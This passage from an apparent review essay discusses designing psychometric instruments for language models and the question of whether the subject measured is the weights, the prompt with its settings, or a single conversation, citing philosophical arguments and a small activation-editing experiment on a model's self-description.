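The most ambitious proposal is to design instruments for models from the start. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a profile of properties that matter when people rely on a model, such as whether its confidence matches its accuracy, how easily users can talk it out of a correct answer, and how stable it is across contexts. Software would generate new test situations and adapt them to the model's answers, making the test harder to memorise. Each profile would apply to one version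 of a model and a stated area of use. Yax and Palminteri similarly advise researchers to start from how a model takes in a task, since it may have only text where a person would see a screen or press a key.

Such instruments avoid questions about parties or headaches, but they lack the decades of evidence about what human scores predict. Like the old items, the new ones can fail to predict behaviour, as Contreras's questionnaire showed. Didenko and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier instruments for measuring models' values and found that only three came with statistics on how stable the results were. Both adapted and new items need outside validation, because consistent answers alone don't show that an instrument measures what it is meant to.

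### Weights, prompt or conversation?

Philosophers who ask whether language models have minds must also decide what counts as one subject. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that the subject is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive replies may come from servers in different cities, and one server handles many conversations at once. Chalmers argues that the weights are also a poor candidate because they don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour across contexts.

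Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that even a single conversation has one lasting subject, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also uses the vectors it computed for earlier tokens. In a small experiment, they used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a conscious being. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they altered the stored vectors for the model's own earlier replies but left the text unchanged, it called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that the model's internal states, as well as the text, help a character persist.

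Researchers don't have to settle which of these is a mind before they measure anything. They do have to decide what a result is about, because that determines what they hold fixed and what they vary:

| Unit | Held fixed | Varied | What the result can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The model version | System instructions, settings, tasks, wordings and conversations | What the model tends to do, or can do, in general |
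| The weights with a prompt and settings | Also the instructions, temperature and reasoning effort | Users' requests, wordings and conversations | How a particular product behaves |
| One conversation | Also everything written so far | Redrawn replies | What is likely to happen next |

Sampling a thousand replies at the same point in one conversation gives good evidence about that conversation but almost none about the weights. Stability can also differ between these levels. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) distinguishes stability between conversations from stability within one. A model might start every conversation in the same character but drift away from it by the twentieth turn, and a study with only one question per conversation would miss the drift.

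Someone choosing a chatbot for a school needs to test the model together with the instructions and settings that the school will use. Outsiders often can't test a closed product without its instructions, because they can't remove the ones the company has hidden. A claim that Llama's concepts resemble people's is about the weights, and it needs evidence from several tasks and prompts, since GPT-3's maps differed from one task to another. Many published claims about what a model prefers are also worded as claims about the weights, although the researchers tested only one kind of prompt. Trhlik and colleagues recommend reporting the settings that produced any such claim.
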